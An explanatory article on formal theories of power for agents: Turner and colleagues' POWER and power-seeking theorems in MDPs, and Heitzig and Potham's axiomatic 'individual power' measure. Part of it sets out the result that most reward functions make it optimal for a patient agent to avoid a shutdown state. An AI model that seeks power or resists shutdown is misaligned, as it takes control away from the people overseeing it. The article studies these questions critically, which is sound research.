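*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's plain-language account of the theory, uses a game to show how average success depends on the player's patience. The player can eat candy or wait, and a player who waits can then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. Candy, chocolate and the hug each last forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A very impatient player compares only the next two states, candy and waiting, and the better of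 their rewards averages 2/3. A very patient player compares the three states that last forever, and the best of their rewards averages 3/4.

POWER cannot exceed the expected reward of the best state in the environment. It reaches this maximum if the agent can move to any state in one step, with certainty, and can stay in whichever it chooses. An agent that can visit a good state but not remain there has less POWER. In one example by Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state that it must leave after one step. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. When γ is close to 1, the agent's POWER in this position is 7/12, the same as in room 2, compared with 2/3 for an agent that can settle in either state.

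Two states have similar POWER if the agent is sure to reach either from the other in one step. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. From the weaker state, the agent can step into the stronger one and follow the best policy from there. It loses at most the reward for a single step, which has a weight of 1 − γ. A patient agent can therefore lose much of its POWER in one step only through a move it can't quickly undo, such as breaking a vase or dying.

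Turner and colleagues argue that POWER also handles sequences of choices better than the original version of empowerment, which measures only the agent's influence on the state after a fixed number of steps. For example, suppose two restaurants each offer two starters and two main courses. In the first, any starter can precede any main course, while in the second the starter determines the main course. In both restaurants, the diner can reach two possible states after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon. If the main course lasts forever and γ is 0.5, the starter and the main course have equal weight, and POWER is about 0.67 in the first restaurant and 0.62 in the second. Turner and colleagues concede that one could fix empowerment by measuring the agent's influence on whole sequences of states, as the version with directed information does.

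### When keeping options open is optimal

An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average. Power-seeking is therefore relative to an alternative and can change from one step to the next. In Turner's example, a clown gains POWER by stealing millions from organised crime, then loses it by burning the money. Power-seeking also depends on how patient the agent is, which γ represents. If one flatmate chooses tonight's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they will both live next year, the first gains more POWER when γ is small and the second gains more when γ is close to 1.

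The main result of Turner and colleagues is that, in environments with certain symmetries, actions that keep more options open are optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" is defined by rearranging a reward function, which means assigning the same rewards to different states. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many of its possible rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

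Suppose an agent reaches a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to a machine that serves only tea, and the right branch leads to one that serves coffee or soup. If the agent's reward depends only on which drink it gets, and the drinks are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six ways to assign the rewards. Tea is the best drink in two of them and coffee or soup is the best in the other four, so the right branch is optimal twice as often.

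The general proof pairs reward functions instead of counting them. Suppose a reward function makes the left branch strictly better. If the rewards of tea and coffee are swapped, along with those of the two places where the machines stand, the agent can collect on the right whatever it could previously collect on the left, so the right branch becomes strictly better. Each reward function that favours the left therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so at least as many favour the right as the left. More can favour the right, because soup has no counterpart on the left.

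Turner and colleagues state the condition exactly by recording, for every policy, how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. The right branch must contain a copy of the left, meaning that some pairwise swap of states turns every record possible after going left into one possible after going right. The claim about optimal actions also requires that the agent can enter each branch only by choosing it at the fork. The claim that going right seeks more POWER requires that the agent cannot return to the fork after going left. Under these conditions, the result holds for every discount factor.

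On AXRP, Turner illustrates the condition with someone who needs groceries and can phone a friend, either to ask for a lift or to say "I hate you, get out of my life". Everything she could do after the insult has a counterpart after asking for a lift, and asking also means she might get one. He calls the requirement delicate because the match must be perfect. If the right-hand corridor were one step longer than the left, the coffee would take longer to reach than the tea, so no relabelling could match the two and this version of the theorem would not apply.

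A second version avoids the problem by considering only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For them, a one-step delay makes no difference. Only their ending matters, which is either a state they never leave or a cycle of states they repeat forever. If one set of endings contains a copy of another, and no other ending worth choosing involves any of the same states, then for most reward functions the agent does at least as well to end up in the larger set. It follows that, for any given state, most reward functions make it optimal not to stay there forever, provided the agent could stay in some other state instead.

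Turner applies this to a position in noughts and crosses with random rewards for the final boards. All but one of the moves end the game, and the remaining move leads to a choice among five other endings. For a patient player, that move has a 50 per cent chance of being optimal, compared with 10 per cent for each of the others. Turner and colleagues likewise conclude that if a model represents shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, most reward functions make it optimal for a patient agent to stay on.

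The result depends on how the model represents endings. Turner and colleagues use the example of the video game Pac-Man, where a player who survives can reach thousands of endings that a player who dies at once cannot. Filan points out on AXRP that this example works only if the final screens differ, for instance by showing the score. If every game ends with an identical screen, a player who cares only about the infinite future has no reason to delay the ending. Turner accepts this and agrees that such extremely patient agents are then a poor model of how an intelligent player would behave.

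### Detours

Optimal policies do not always seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet when rewards are uniformly random, the first move is optimal only a third of the time.

On AXRP, Turner gives an example of an action that increases power but isn't optimal for most goals. An agent can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and it can use a step to upgrade its teleporter to reach that spot too. The upgrade slightly increases the agent's power, but for almost every destination the agent would do better to leave at once. POWER averages gains across goals, so large gains for a few goals can raise it. Whether an action is usually optimal depends instead on how many goals it benefits, however slightly. The theorem holds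 at forks, where the agent gives up one set of endings to get the other, so its conditions require the sets to be separate. The teleporter case doesn't meet these conditions because the agent can reach nearly every destination either way.

### The choice of distribution

A distribution of reward functions that rewards only one state gives that state the maximum POWER, even if it is a dead end. Turner and colleagues therefore rearrange the distribution among the states, as they do with a single reward function, and check which position has more POWER in more of the rearrangements. A distribution that favours the dead end is then outnumbered by its rearrangements that favour states elsewhere.

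This does not settle every comparison. Tarsney's impossibility proof uses two positions. In the first, the agent eliminates one of three outcomes, and in the second, it gets a 3/5 chance of its favourite. With independent uniform rewards, the three outcomes are worth 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on average, from best to worst, so the first position scores 0.625 and the second 0.6. If instead one outcome, picked at random, has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the first scores 0.5 and the second 0.6. Both distributions treat all outcomes alike, so rearranging the outcomes doesn't change either result. Someone has to decide which distribution better describes the agent's possible goals.

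The scores also depend on how finely the model divides the world into states. Suppose room 3 has two identical buttons, and each state records which one the occupant pressed. "Tea after pressing left" and "tea after pressing right" are now different states with independent rewards. The occupant can choose the button whose two outcomes are better on average, so her POWER rises from 0.5 to about 0.62, even though she has no more influence over the drink. Some agents might care which button they pressed, but few people's goals would give the same drink unrelated values depending on the button.

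The theorem avoids the uniform distribution, but it still relies on an assumption about which goals are typical, because it counts all rearrangements of a reward function equally. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements may be much more likely in practice than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. To conclude from the theorem that a particular system will probably seek power, we would need a reason to think its reward function resembles a random pick from the rearrangements.

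### Optimal play and trained agents

POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward function, which can be unrealistic, as the winning lottery ticket shows. Turner and colleagues define a variant that uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function instead of the optimal one. In their example, an environment has five possible endings, two of which the agent can reach only by finding the one right action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, the variant gives 1/2 to an agent that acts at random, 3/4 to one that has learned to reach the three easy endings, and 5/6 to one that can reach all five. An agent can therefore gain power in this sense by learning, even if its situation stays the same.

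The theorem, however, is about optimal policies in fully observable environments with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold more widely, but cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that they had not proved a superintelligent AI would seek power.

Turner later became much more critical. In May 2023 he added a note to his plain-language account, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He objected that the theory treats the reward function as the agent's goal, whereas in neural network training, reward determines how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, and a network that has earned high reward need not be pursuing reward. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, finds insufficient evidence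 that future language models would threaten humanity without anybody setting them a large-scale task. He also regrets the thousands of hours he spent proving theorems about power-seeking.

Part of the argument still holds when an agent doesn't choose optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers decision rules ranging from optimal to random choice, including choices based on what an agent has learned from its environment. The paper relies on retargetability, which means roughly that changing an agent's goal redirects its choices. The proof by swapping needs little more than this. Suppose that, at the fork in the corridor, an agent takes the branch with its favourite drink only nine times in ten, whichever drink that is. It is still more likely to go right than left for four of the six assignments of rewards.

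An agent that always turned left out of habit would not be retargetable, because no change in the rewards would make it turn right. The extended result therefore applies to a trained system only if changing its training goal would redirect its behaviour in this way. In a 2023 note, Turner describes the later paper as treating reward functions more realistically, but finding out whether a particular training process produces a retargetable agent requires examining that process, not just the structure of the environment.

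## Power as the effective number of attainable goals

POWER gives the occupant of room 3 a score of 0.5 for a drink she can't influence, and it isn't additive across unconnected choices. The third family of measures also scores how well an agent could do on each possible goal, but it sums the scores instead of averaging them, so the total works like a count of attainable goals. The main example is individual power, which Heitzig and Potham published in August 2026.

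Heitzig and Potham start from the idea that power is the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, whichever of them the person holds. The idea comes from Amartya Sen's capability approach to welfare, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and to be. Heitzig and Potham also wanted a quantity that an AI system could use to protect the power of the people around it without knowing what those people want. In their view, the system shouldn't depend on finding out people's goals, because goals change and several goals can explain the same behaviour. If the system considers every goal a person might have, it needs to know only what can happen in the world and how the person would act for each goal.

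The calculation rates the person's capability for each goal from 0 to 1, then combines these ratings into a single score.

### Capability for a single goal

Heitzig and Potham want one rule for capability that works in every game form, whatever policies the agents follow. They propose six axioms for it:

- **C1, consequentialism.** Capability depends only on how probable each course of events is when the person pursues the goal and everyone else behaves as the model predicts.
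- **C2, zero.** Capability is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal.
- **C3, upper bound.** Capability is 1 if the goal already holds and below 1 otherwise, because a goal can become irrelevant before the person attains it.
- **C4, recursion.** Until the goal holds or the situation ends, capability depends only on how probable each level of capability is one step later.
- **C5, increase.** This dependence is continuous, and better prospects always mean higher capability.
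- **C6, independence.** If two states have the same chance of leading to some third state, the capability in that third state doesn't affect which of the two has the higher capability.

As an example of C6, suppose two routes from York to Leeds each carry a 10 per cent risk of stranding the traveller in Selby. If one route is better than the other, it should still be better after a taxi firm opens in Selby, because the taxis help equally on both routes.

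Decision theorists will recognise C6 as the independence axiom behind expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose ranking of lotteries is continuous and independent in this sense ranks them by the average of some quantity. Heitzig and Potham apply this theorem to lotteries whose prizes are levels of capability one step later. They prove that, as long as the goal doesn't yet hold and the situation hasn't ended,

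C(s, g) = F( E[ f(C(s′, g)) ] ),

where s′ is the next state, and f and F are continuous, increasing functions with F(f(0)) = 0 and F(f(1)) < 1. The axioms don't determine f and F any further. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest pair, in which f leaves capability unchanged and F multiplies the average by a discount factor γ. This gives the recursion:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal g holds in state s.
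- C(s, g) = 0 if the situation has ended without g.
- C(s, g) = γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, g) · C(s′, g) otherwise.

Here P(s′ | s, g) is the probability of moving from s to s′ when the person pursues g. Working backwards from the final states gives the capability, which is the discounted probability of attaining the goal. For the traveller in York, the capability is 0.729 with the slow train and 0.72 with the fast one.

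Heitzig and Potham considered adding axioms until only one formula remained. But they found stricter conditions on lotteries hard to defend outside rational choice theory, and they would have needed complicated notation to state conditions on how capability should change when the model becomes more detailed. They concluded that it was "more honest to make a pragmatic choice".

The choice of F can change which of two states ranks higher. Suppose F squares the average before multiplying it by γ, which the axioms also allow. With γ = 0.9 per hour, a certain arrival in two hours scores the same as a 90 per cent chance of arriving in one hour under both formulas. A certain arrival in three hours scores the same as an 81 per cent chance of arriving in one hour under the simple formula, but only a 73 per cent chance under the squared one. The fast train has an 80 per cent chance, so it ranks below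 the slow train under the simple formula and above it under the squared one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the axioms as fixing capability up to a monotone transform, which is a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. The axioms leave more open than that, since no discount factor makes the simple formula give both the 90 and 73 per cent values.

Heitzig and Potham call capability a hybrid of reachability, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, and attainable utility. Like reachability, it does not depend on what happens after the goal is first reached, so a traveller gains nothing by staying in Leeds all afternoon. But the goal can be any set of states, and the person follows the policy that the model attributes to them, which need not be the best one. Capability never exceeds 1, so no single goal can dominate the total, as one could if the measure added up unbounded utilities.

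### Seven axioms for combining goals

The second step combines a person's capabilities for all the goals in the goal family. Heitzig and Potham again propose axioms that should hold in every game form:

- **I1, neutrality.** Power depends on how often each level of capability occurs in the goal family, and not on which goals have which level.
- **I2, increase.** Power changes continuously with capability, and more capability for any goal means more power.
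- **I3, independence.** If the capability for some goal is the same in two states, its level doesn't affect which state gives more power.
- **I4, unreachable goals.** Adding a goal with a capability of 0 doesn't change power.
- **I5, reliability preference.** Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- **I6, delay invariance.** Multiplying all capabilities in two states by the same discount doesn't change which state gives more power.
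- **I7, additivity.** If a person faces two unconnected situations, and each goal for the whole consists of one goal from each, the power of the whole is the sum of the two powers.

They also require coverage, meaning that every state belongs to at least one goal in the family. A person therefore always has at least one goal that already holds.

### From the axioms to the formula

Independence makes the score a sum. Suppose the traveller might want to go to Leeds, London or Glasgow. Under I3, the amount of extra capability for London that would make up for a given loss of capability for Leeds doesn't depend on how easily she could reach Glasgow. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1959 that a continuous ranking with this property must come from adding up a separate contribution for each item. By neutrality, every goal contributes according to the same function, so

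I(s) = F( Σ_g f(C(s, g)) ),

where F and f are continuous and increasing. These are new functions, unrelated to those in the capability formula.

So far, F and f could differ between a family of ten goals and a family of eleven. I4 prevents this, because adding an unreachable goal turns the smaller family into the larger and must leave the score unchanged. It also fixes f(0) at 0, so an unreachable goal contributes nothing. Debreu's theorem needs at least three items, but I4 extends the result to a family of two goals, since adding an unreachable one makes three.

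The reliability preference determines how f curves. It reverses the Pigou-Dalton principle of welfare economics, under which transferring income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement. Suppose the capabilities for two goals change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. I5 requires power to rise, so f must increase more from 0.6 to 0.7 than it decreases from 0.4 to 0.3. Since this must hold for every such pair, f must get steeper as capability increases, which makes it strictly convex. In this example, the sum of the squares rises from 0.52 to 0.58, as I5 requires, but the sum of the square roots falls.

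Many convex functions fail the next test, delay invariance. With f(C) = C² + C³, one certain goal contributes 2, slightly more than the 1.97 from two goals that each have a capability of 0.75. If a delay halves every capability, the contributions become 0.375 and 0.387, and the order reverses. Heitzig and Potham find this unacceptable, because someone who prefers one room to another should also prefer a waiting room that leads to the first over an equally slow one that leads to the second.

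Up to constants, only logarithms and powers, positive or negative, preserve the order under every common discount. Logarithms and negative powers are undefined at 0, but f(0) must be 0, so only positive powers remain. Thus f(C) is proportional to C^ζ, and ζ must be greater than 1 for f to be convex.

Additivity then determines F. Suppose the traveller has a 0.5 chance of getting a table at her favourite restaurant and, independently, a 0.8 chance of getting a cinema ticket. Her capability for having both is 0.4, the product of the two. When capabilities multiply like this, the sum over all combinations of goals equals the sum for one situation times the sum for the other. F must therefore turn products into sums, as the score did for dinners and films, so it has to be a logarithm. Measured in bits, individual power is

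I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ > 1.

The sum inside the logarithm is the effective number of attainable goals. If a person can choose any one of k goals and attain it for certain, each contributes 1, so the effective number is k and power is log₂ k bits. Two goals give 1 bit, and eight goals give 3 bits. A goal with a capability of 0.5 counts as a quarter of a goal when ζ = 2.

### Dropping one axiom at a time

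Each row of the table shows a formula that would become possible without one of the axioms.

| Axiom dropped | What the other axioms would allow |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | a sum that gives some goals more weight, after a change to I5 |
| Increase | −log₂ Σ √C, which falls when goals become easier |
| Independence | the average of the scores for two exponents, such as 2 and 3 |
| Unreachable goals | the logarithm of the average of C^ζ instead of the sum |
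| Reliability preference | any positive exponent, including 1 and ½ |
| Delay invariance | nothing new, provided that capabilities multiply |
| Additivity | the sum itself, without the logarithm |

I5 would need to change if goals had different weights, because shifting capability from an important goal to a trivial one could then reduce power. The axiom could apply only to goals of equal weight.

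The row for unreachable goals shows how individual power differs from average success. Without I4, power could be an average over the goal family, and adding unreachable goals would lower it. When the family is fixed, averaging divides every state's sum by the same number, so the sum and the average rank all states alike. The two rankings can differ only when comparing situations with different numbers of goals.

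Additivity affects only the scale. Without the logarithm, the states would be in the same order, but adding the power from one situation to the power from another would no longer make sense.

Delay invariance is redundant where additivity holds exactly. Scale f so that f(1) = 1, and suppose one situation has goals with capabilities 1 and a, while the other has goals with capabilities 1 and b. Their combinations have capabilities 1, a, b and ab. Additivity already makes F a logarithm when goals are certain, so it requires

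1 + f(a) + f(b) + f(ab) = (1 + f(a)) · (1 + f(b)).

This simplifies to f(ab) = f(a) · f(b), and the only continuous, increasing functions that satisfy it are power functions. Without either axiom, any convex function that starts at 0 would work, including C² + C³.

### Discounting and coverage

The discount that C3 requires makes additivity inexact. Suppose a person faces two copies of room 1 and presses a button in each at once, with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2. Each room alone gives log₂(2 × 0.81), or about 0.70 bits, so additivity requires 1.39 bits for the pair. But the four combinations of drinks are still one step away, so the discount applies only once to each combination. The pair therefore gives log₂(4 × 0.81), or about 1.70 bits. With the same discount, k certain goals that are one step away score about 0.30 bits less than log₂ k.

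A different problem is that coverage prevents delay invariance, taken literally, from ever applying. Coverage guarantees a goal that already holds and has a capability of 1, so no state can exist in which a discount has reduced every capability. The proof avoids this by treating any list of numbers between 0 and 1, except one that is all 0s, as a possible list of capabilities. The result is sound for such lists, but many of them cannot occur in a game form that satisfies coverage.

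Without coverage, a person might be unable to attain any goal. Combining this situation with any other would still leave nothing attainable, so additivity would require a score that stays the same whatever is added to it, and no finite number does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop coverage anyway and accept a score of minus infinity for someone who can attain nothing. For one-step situations such as the rooms, also leaving out the discount removes both problems. Additivity is then exact, and delay invariance applies whenever the whole situation might fail before it starts, because that risk multiplies every capability by the same factor.

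### The three rooms

The table gives undiscounted individual power for the rooms and the tea machine. The goals are the three outcomes A, B and C, and the person always presses the best button for the goal. Since no goal holds at the start, these figures don't satisfy coverage.

| Situation | Capability for A, B and C | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
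| Room 2 | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 0.58 bits | 0.17 bits | −0.25 bits |
| Room 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 bits | −1 bit | −2 bits |
| Tea machine | 1, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

For room 2 with ζ = 2, each of the two goals contributes 0.75² = 0.5625. The total is 1.125 effective goals, whose logarithm is about 0.17. Room 3 has half an effective goal, so its score is negative. Outcome C contributes nothing in any room, so removing it from the family wouldn't change any of the figures.

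All three exponents rank room 1 above room 2 and room 2 above room 3. The tea machine ties with room 3 when ζ = 1, as it does under POWER, but ranks above it for any larger exponent, because one certain goal then counts for more than two goals with a 50% chance each. Whether a person at the tea machine has more power than a person in room 3 is debatable, since neither has any choice.

If standing in front of the buttons also counts as a goal, the family satisfies coverage. That goal already holds, so it adds 1 to every sum. With ζ = 2, the rooms then score about 1.58, 1.09 and 0.58 bits. Their order is the same as before, but no score is negative.

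### From the 2025 version to the 2026 version

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had already proposed the same logarithm of a sum of powers, but they derived less of it from axioms. The sum followed from independence, but they chose the power function as the simplest way to ensure that an AI system's policy wouldn't change if some new uncertainty reduced every chance of success by the same factor, a requirement that later became delay invariance. They called the choice of the outer function "somewhat arbitrary" and used the logarithm partly because it gives a score in bits. The 2026 version proves that both functions follow from the reliability, delay and additivity axioms.

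The recursion for capability also changed. The 2025 version gave a reward of 1 for each step spent in a goal state, so a person could have collected more than 1 by staying there. To prevent this, Heitzig and Potham allowed only goals whose states can't follow one another, such as being in Leeds at exactly noon. The 2026 recursion stops at the first success, which makes this restriction unnecessary and also allows goals such as being in Leeds by noon.

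The earlier measure assumed a particular model of human behaviour, in which people act partly out of habit and partly by imperfect calculation, and expect the worst from a robot that has not committed itself to a course of action. Heitzig and Potham did not consider this last assumption realistic, but included it to give the robot a reason to make binding commitments. The 2026 formula works with any model of how people would act for each goal. An appendix uses a similar mixture of habit and calculation, but only as an example.

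The 2025 paper also tested whether a simulated robot could learn to act on the measure. On a small grid, a locked door separated a person from part of the space, and every open cell was a possible goal. With ζ = 2, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, although it never knew which cell the person wanted to reach. The test shows that a program can compute the measure and act on it. It is only weak evidence that the formula is right, because any measure that rises when the person can reach more cells would favour opening the door.

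Both versions combine several people's scores so that gains for powerful people count for less. At the setting chosen in 2025, no gain to one other person who already has at least one bit of power can offset taking away someone's last bit. The 2026 version then combines these totals over time and possible futures, favouring steady power over power that rises and falls or depends on chance.

### Choosing the reliability exponent

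The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1. A larger ζ increases the number of uncertain goals needed to match a certain one. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses with four different outcomes between them, so that she can attain each outcome with probability 0.5. With ζ = 1, the effective number is 2, the same as for a choice between two certain outcomes. With ζ = 2, it is 1, and she would need a choice of four coin tosses, with eight different outcomes, to match the two certain ones.

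Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural value. Their main argument compares three situations with k possible outcomes, each of which is a goal:

- If the person can bring about any outcome for certain, power is log₂ k, whatever ζ is.
- If the same outcome always occurs, power is 0, whatever ζ is.
- If every outcome has a probability of 1/k regardless of what the person does, power is (1 − ζ) · log₂ k.

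They suggest that the person is all-powerful in the first situation, that neither the person nor nature has any power in the second, and that nature is all-powerful in the last. By symmetry, the last score should be as far below 0 as the first is above it, so it should be −log₂ k, which requires ζ = 2. For two outcomes, the scores are 1 bit for room 1, 0 bits for the tea machine and −1 bit for room 3.

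This argument is a reason to find an exponent of 2 convenient, but it doesn't show that other values are wrong. None of the axioms is about nature's power, and it isn't obvious that nature is most powerful when a coin toss decides the drink and powerless when a machine always serves tea. The occupant has no influence over the drink in either case. An exponent of 1 would score both cases at 0, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 1 when the occupant can't affect them. The reliability preference excludes an exponent of exactly 1, but it allows values as close to 1 as 1.01.

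The symmetry also depends on scores below zero. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham allowed negative power and recommended that every course of events fulfil exactly one goal. In the 2026 version, coverage guarantees that at least one goal already holds, so power is never negative and can no longer range from −log₂ k to log₂ k. The appendix that argues for ζ = 2 uses goal families that violate coverage at the starting state.

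Heitzig and Potham add that ζ = 2 gives a simple formula for the related version of empowerment, and point to a connection with collision entropy, which measures uncertainty by how likely two independent draws are to match. When a person has no influence and each outcome is a goal, individual power with ζ = 2 is the base-2 logarithm of the probability of a match. Two drinks from room 3 match half the time, which gives −1 bit, and two drinks from the tea machine always match, which gives 0. The exponent therefore makes the score depend on how predictable the world is, as well as on what the person can change.

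Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a more general interpretation, in which an observer knows the goal family but not the person's goal, considers all N goals equally likely, and treats C^ζ as the probability of some abstract success. Individual power is then log₂ N plus the logarithm of the overall probability of success. When ζ = 1, success means attaining the goal. When ζ = 2, it can be interpreted as attaining the same goal in both of two independent attempts, which happens 56 per cent of the time in room 2. On this reading, the exponent sets how reliably a person must be able to do something before we say they can do it.

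Different values of the exponent ζ could suit different purposes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow any ζ of at least 1 and use 1 in their simulations, while Heitzig and Potham list ζ among the normative parameters of their framework. Room 2 gives more power than the tea machine up to a ζ of about 2.41, and less above that.

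## Which goals count, and what happens to unreachable ones

Individual power depends on the goal family as well as on the exponent. Nobody can list everything a person might want, and any long list will include things she can't have. Under Heitzig and Potham's axiom I4, adding such goals to the list doesn't change her power score. Her power does change, however, when a goal she could reach becomes unreachable.

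### Adding a goal and losing one

Suppose a drinks machine serves tea, coffee, soup or juice on request. If these four drinks are the goals and we leave out the discount, the user's power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If we add champagne, which the machine doesn't serve, to the list of goals, her power is still 2 bits because she can do exactly what she could do before. Heitzig and Potham even allow a goal that holds in no state, such as a cup that is both full and empty, and it would be odd if adding one made everyone less powerful.

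If the machine runs out of soup, the user's capability for soup falls from 1 to 0 and the sum falls from 4 to 3. Her power drops to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This drop follows axiom I2, which requires power to fall when the capability for one goal falls and the others stay the same. Axiom I4 doesn't apply, because the list of goals hasn't changed.

I4 also ensures that a loss still shows in the measure if the modeller later shortens the list. Once the soup has run out, the modeller might remove it from the list as unrealistic, but power is 1.58 bits either way. Average capability, by contrast, falls from 1 to 0.75 when the soup runs out, then returns to 1 when the modeller removes it, which hides the loss.

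### Sum, mean and product

The table shows four ways of combining the capabilities in room 1. At first the list contains only A and B. Then someone adds C, which no button produces, and after that the button for B breaks.

| Combination | A and B listed | C added | Button for B breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest | 1 | 1 | 1 |

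Only the sum both stays the same when the list gets longer and falls when the button breaks. The mean falls by the same amount in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone whether the room has got worse or the list has got longer. The largest capability stays at 1 throughout because one goal is still certain to be attained.

The product of the success probabilities for each goal is the probability of succeeding at every goal in separate attempts. It could suit a short list of necessities, such as food, water and shelter, where lacking one is a disaster whatever else a person has. For a list of everything someone might want, the product would be zero for everybody, so losing the ability to attain more goals could not lower it.

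Adding C to the list lowers the mean, but with independent uniform rewards it leaves room 1's POWER at 2/3, even though POWER is also an average. The mean divides a fixed total weight among the goals, so a new goal reduces the weight on the others. POWER averages over reward functions, each of which gives a value to every outcome. Adding C gives each reward function a value for C but doesn't change the distribution of the values for A and B, so the occupant can still get whichever of those two has the higher reward. If the button for B breaks, she can get only A, and POWER falls to 1/2.

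This depends on the distribution. Suppose that one outcome, picked at random, has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. Adding C then lowers the probability that A or B is the rewarded outcome from 1 to 2/3, so POWER falls from 1 to 2/3, just as the mean does. Adding an unreachable state is harmless only if it doesn't change how the rewards of the reachable states are distributed.

### A count or a share

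There is a case for letting unreachable goals lower the score. Suppose two neighbours can each attain the same 20 goals, and then a new airport brings another 80 within reach of the one who can afford to fly. The other neighbour's individual power stays at log₂ 20, about 4.32 bits, but her share of the goals that people in the town can attain falls from 100% to 20%. It seems reasonable to call her newly deprived, and a count of her own attainable goals can't show this. Heitzig and Potham's population total would rise, since it rises whenever one person gains power and nobody loses any.

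A defender of I4 can reply that comparing the neighbours' scores, 4.32 bits and 6.64 bits, already shows the inequality, so neither score needs to include it. Calculating a share also requires a list of goals with a definite length, and a list of everything one might want has no definite length. Anyone can add trips to the Moon, to Mars and to each star in turn, and each addition brings everyone's share closer to zero.

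An agent's share can also rise when it gives up on goals it can't attain. If the poorer neighbour stops hoping to fly, and the modeller removes the 80 destinations from her list, her share returns to 100 per cent, but her count stays at 20 because she can't travel any further than before.

A share is therefore informative only with a defensible reference list, such as a list of basic needs or of what other people in the same town can do. With such a list, we can report both figures. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write individual power, I, as log₂ N plus the logarithm of the average of C^ζ, where N is the number of goals on the list. The shortfall in bits is then log₂ N − I, which is zero only for someone who can attain every listed goal for certain. In room 1 with goal C on the list, the shortfall is 1.58 − 1 = 0.58 bits.

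Unlike the count, the share can also measure how often an observer guesses the occupant's goal correctly. Suppose the observer sees the drink and guesses that the occupant got what she wanted. If A, B and C are equally likely to be her goal, the observer is right two thirds of the time in room 1. Without C on the list, the observer would always be right. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the share as a lower limit on how often such an observer guesses correctly.

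### When nothing on the list is attainable

Any number of unreachable goals can be included without lowering the measure, as long as at least one other goal is attainable. If every capability is zero, the sum is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham's coverage requirement prevents this by ensuring that the current state always fulfils some goal.

They call coverage a very weak form of neutrality about goals, and a single goal that holds in every state would satisfy it. But coverage also means that someone locked in a cell has attained something she might have wanted. If the list includes "be in the cell", "be indoors", "be in Yorkshire" and "be outside London", a prisoner in York who can do nothing scores 2 bits. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham recommended that every course of events satisfy exactly one goal. That rule would prevent such overlaps but allow negative scores.

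Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop coverage because they want to exclude goals that hold before the person has acted. A score of minus infinity does no harm in their work, since they use the score only to calculate a lower limit on another quantity, and they replace any negative limit with zero. It would do more harm in a system that acts on Heitzig and Potham's total for a population, which is

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h),

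where h runs over the people and ξ is a positive number that sets the aversion to inequality. If one person's power is minus infinity, her term in the sum is infinite and the total is minus infinity, whatever everyone else can do. If the system can't help her, all its options have the same score, so the total gives it no reason to protect the others.

### Splitting a goal

The choice of which attainable goals to list matters much more. Suppose we replace A in room 1 with two goals, tea in a red cup and tea in a blue cup. Either the occupant can choose the cup, or the machine picks one at random. The table also shows the measures from the other two families, with the cups as separate outcomes.

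| Measure | A not split | Occupant chooses the cup | Machine picks the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual power, ζ = 1 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

If the occupant can choose the cup, she has an ability that was missing from the first list, and all the measures rise. If the machine picks the cup, she can still get tea for certain, but each cup has a capability of 0.5 and contributes 0.25 at ζ = 2. Tea therefore counts as half a goal, and the effective number of goals falls from 2 to 1.5.

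If an agent can attain a goal with certainty, but chance determines which of m equally likely variants it gets, the variants counted as separate goals contribute m · (1/m)^ζ in total, which is 1/m when ζ = 2. For example, if we split having tea into a thousand goals, one for each equally likely pattern the leaves could form in the cup, together they would contribute only 1/1000. The total stays at 1 only when ζ = 1, which the preference for reliability rules out. If every goal is split in the same way, all scores fall by the same number of bits and the ranking stays the same, but uneven splitting can change it.

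Keeping the original goal alongside its variants doesn't solve the problem. If the list contains tea, tea in a red cup, tea in a blue cup and coffee, the score when the machine picks the cup is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 bits, which is more than before the split.

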